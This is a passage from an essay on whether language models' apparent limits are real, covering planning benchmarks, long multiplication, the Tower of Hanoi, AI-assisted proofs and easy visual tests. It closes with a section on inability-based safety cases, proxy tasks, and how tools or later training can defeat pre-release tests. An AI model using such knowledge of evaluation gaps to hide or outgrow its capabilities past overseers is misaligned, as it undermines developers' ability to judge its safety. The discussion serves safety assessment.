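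o1-preview also had weaknesses. It solved only 24 percent of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 moves. Of 100 problems altered to be impossible, it recognised 27 as impossible and confidently gave a plan for 54. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per hundred problems, against less than $2 for GPT-4. An ordinary planning program solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each, with a guarantee that its answers were correct.

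Most of the gap on larger problems has since closed. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Without tools, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of three leading planning programs solved 234. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues attribute this improvement to training for reasoning.

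Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. It often recognised the domain anyway, for example by identifying a box-pushing puzzle from its structure, so it may have had some help from memory. But its total fell by only seven in the four domains it never recognised.

Such judgments can become outdated quickly. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) left out Floortile, a domain about robots painting floor tiles, because no existing method achieved "any non-trivial accuracy" on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved 25 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 Floortile problems, although the two sets of problems were different. Planning programs still use far less computation, perform clearly better in some domains, and are much better at finding the shortest plan.

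### Multiplying long numbers

Nouha Dziri and colleagues, in *Faith and Fate* (2023), tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem that is solved by first solving smaller versions of it. GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. After they trained GPT-3 on many examples, some with the working written out, it did well on problems of the sizes it had trained on but badly on larger ones. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations seen in training and had not learned the general method.

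Dziri and colleagues added a mathematical argument about long calculations, which leads to the same formula as LeCun's argument about compounding errors when a chance of recovery is included. They expected recovery to be much rarer than error, because mistakes in arithmetic rarely cancel out by accident. If a correct calculation has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step, and a wrong one has a 0.1 percent chance of becoming correct again, a long calculation ends correctly at most about 9 percent of the time. Their expectation is reasonable only for a model that never checks its work. The argument went further than reporting a present limit, but because it depended on that expectation, it did not show that transformers cannot multiply.

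In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues taught GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy. They first trained it to write out every intermediate step, then gradually removed the steps until the model gave the answer directly. With standard training, the same model could not get beyond multiplying two four-digit numbers, so the improvement came from the change in training rather than a larger model or tools.

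Models also had trouble applying a method to numbers longer than those in training, which was a separate problem. In 2024, Sean McLeish and colleagues made progress on this for addition by marking each digit with its position in the number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their models added 100-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy. This required a small change to the design, so Dziri and colleagues seem to have found a real weakness in the standard transformer, though one that was fairly easy to fix. The problem matters less in everyday use, because a model that can run programs can use a program for long multiplications.

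### The Tower of Hanoi and the river crossing

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Many commentators took this as proof that the models do not really reason.

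The first objection to appear was that the models had run out of room to write. A tower of $N$ disks takes $2^N-1$ moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, after correcting an earlier version that said 5. The models could write about 64,000 tokens, so a single list of moves would fit if

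$$10\,(2^N-1) \le 64{,}000$$

which allows up to 12 disks. If a model rewrote the whole list after every move, it would run out of room at seven. The objection is therefore decisive for the largest towers. But the models had already failed at ten disks, where a single list takes only about 10,000 tokens.

The river-crossing puzzle had a worse flaw. Pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that Apple's three-person boat made the puzzle impossible with more than five pairs, yet models that didn't solve these versions were marked as failing. When the boat was large enough to make the puzzles solvable, models easily solved them with more than 100 pairs.

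Shojaee and colleagues replied that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. They also argued that a boat that holds four changes the puzzle so much that it no longer tests planning well. Both points seem fair. The impossible puzzles should not have counted, but the failures on small ones were real. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also found that models still struggled with about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, even when they could solve it in stages.

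The Apple group also found that giving the models an explicit algorithm for the puzzle made no meaningful difference, although the models then only had to follow the steps. A computer program can follow such steps perfectly, and models are good at writing programs. The *Comment* reports that the models tested did very well when asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. Zhao Song and colleagues later found that reasoning models given a program interpreter and a scratchpad beat ordinary models at every level of difficulty.

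In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a wrong move. They told a small language model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time and used repeated votes to catch errors. This system corrected the model's mistakes before they could build up, although the model itself was no better at long calculations than before.

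The Apple group mostly described a present limit, writing that current models "may have limited capability" to keep to constraints while planning. They also suggested "a more fundamental failure mode", but their tests of a few models from one generation, without tools, could not establish this. GPT-5, also without tools, later produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. That is longer than the solution for ten disks, although planning lift journeys is a different sort of problem.

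### New mathematics

If language models could only retrieve and recombine what people had written, they should not be able to prove any important result that people had not already proved. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was among those who defended weaker versions of this view. He argued in 2025 that developers were training models to be obedient students, which would answer questions well but not make discoveries like Einstein's.

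In August 2026, Anthropic published a new result by Claude about the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude wrote it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The Riemann hypothesis, first stated in 1859, is the conjecture that all the points where this function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Claude had not been able to prove the hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said it was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

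On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that OpenAI had written its results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper in English.

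The length of the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis hardly matters for checking it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the same day that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), having used two independent tools to confirm that it proves the accepted statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step, and two of them come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

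The new 17-million-line proof refutes the claim that language models cannot help produce important new mathematics. It doesn't show that they can do all of it alone, since Alpöge chose the general approach and guided the early work before Claude overtook him near the end. Claude did, however, produce its 3SUM algorithm without human input. Mathematicians still have to work out what the new proof means, because it is too long for anyone to read.

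The statement in Scientific American was true when it appeared and properly limited to the present. Forecasts were less accurate. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky adds that with earlier results, people could reasonably suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. That suspicion is harder to apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

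### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Models that help prove famous theorems still make mistakes that few people would. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

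The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. The same five models averaged 86 percent on a stricter test, which required a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Small error rates add up in such a test. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of getting four answers in a row right.

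Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had failed, so the scores do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Given four tries, the best five models succeeded at least once on every family of questions, so no family was beyond them. Their remaining failure was inconsistency, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use a model without checking its answers.

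Errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text, possibly because it cannot recover a detail that the model missed in the picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a November test with 2,876 visual questions, also found consistent weaknesses.

In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* found a much larger gap between people and AI models. Its tasks include counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1 percent on its 85 questions. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, scored 10.6 percent and got every question wrong in 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 percent.

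This is the best current evidence for a limit on what leading models can see, but it doesn't show that their design prevents them from doing better, because none of these tests separates the effects of design from those of training. Results on disguised Blocksworld once looked at least as bad, with most models scoring at or near zero. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, different models also tended to succeed on different questions, which is weak evidence that no common barrier stops them all.

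### Inability as a safety argument

Claims about what AI cannot do have more serious consequences when developers use them to show that a model is safe to release. Such a claim can form part of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

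An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it, or somebody using it, tried. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how to make one. A team of experts lists the ways that someone could use the model to do harm, then designs proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler tasks that anyone doing harm in one of those ways would have to be able to do. If the model fails these tasks even after testers have done their best to draw out its abilities, the experts conclude that it cannot cause the harm either. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same steps to cyberattacks.

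The conclusion depends on several premises that *Safety Cases* states openly. The experts must be about as good as real attackers at thinking of routes to harm. Extra training must reliably bring out whatever the model can do on the proxy tasks. The model must also stay incapable while people use and modify it. Together, these premises assume that the testing was complete, so that nobody will find a route, a training method or an addition to the model that the testers missed.

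Tools and prompts give the strongest reason to doubt this assumption, because people can add them after the tests. GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems alone. When software pointed out the mistakes in its plans and it could try again, it solved 82 percent of a sample, a figure that Valmeekam and colleagues cite in support of combining models with checkers. Kambhampati's group could reasonably exclude such help when studying what models can do by themselves, but a safety assessor needs to include it because attackers will use whatever works.

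Assessors should test a model with the best tools available today, but they cannot test it with methods that have not been invented yet. A clear failure on tasks much easier than the harmful one therefore supports a stronger argument than a narrow failure on a hard task, because a new method would have to improve the model's performance much more.

Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 show how hard it can be to judge the margin. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the company's safety report. Teams used the model in exercises, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. No team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The teams also had significant practical problems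 with the software and tools around the model, so better software might raise the scores without any change to the model.

Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but objected to the method, in which each model scores somewhat better than the last and the company then decides whether the new scores are high enough, without having made clear what score would be. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures and cause a step change. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," he wrote.

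The record on planning partly supports him. Extrapolating from the scores of GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama on the disguised problems would not have predicted o1-preview's score of 317. But the existing test detected the jump within a week of o1-preview's release, and a developer who ran it before release would have known sooner. Tests do not have to predict such jumps if developers repeat them on every new model and act on the results before anyone else can use the model.

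That safeguard fails when the change comes after release, from a better prompt, a new tool or further training by somebody else. Developers could repeat the tests whenever such methods improve and withdraw a model they host if it no longer passes, but they cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that inability arguments will dominate early safety cases but will be replaced as models become more capable. Developers will then have to argue that their safeguards prevent a capable model from doing unacceptable harm.
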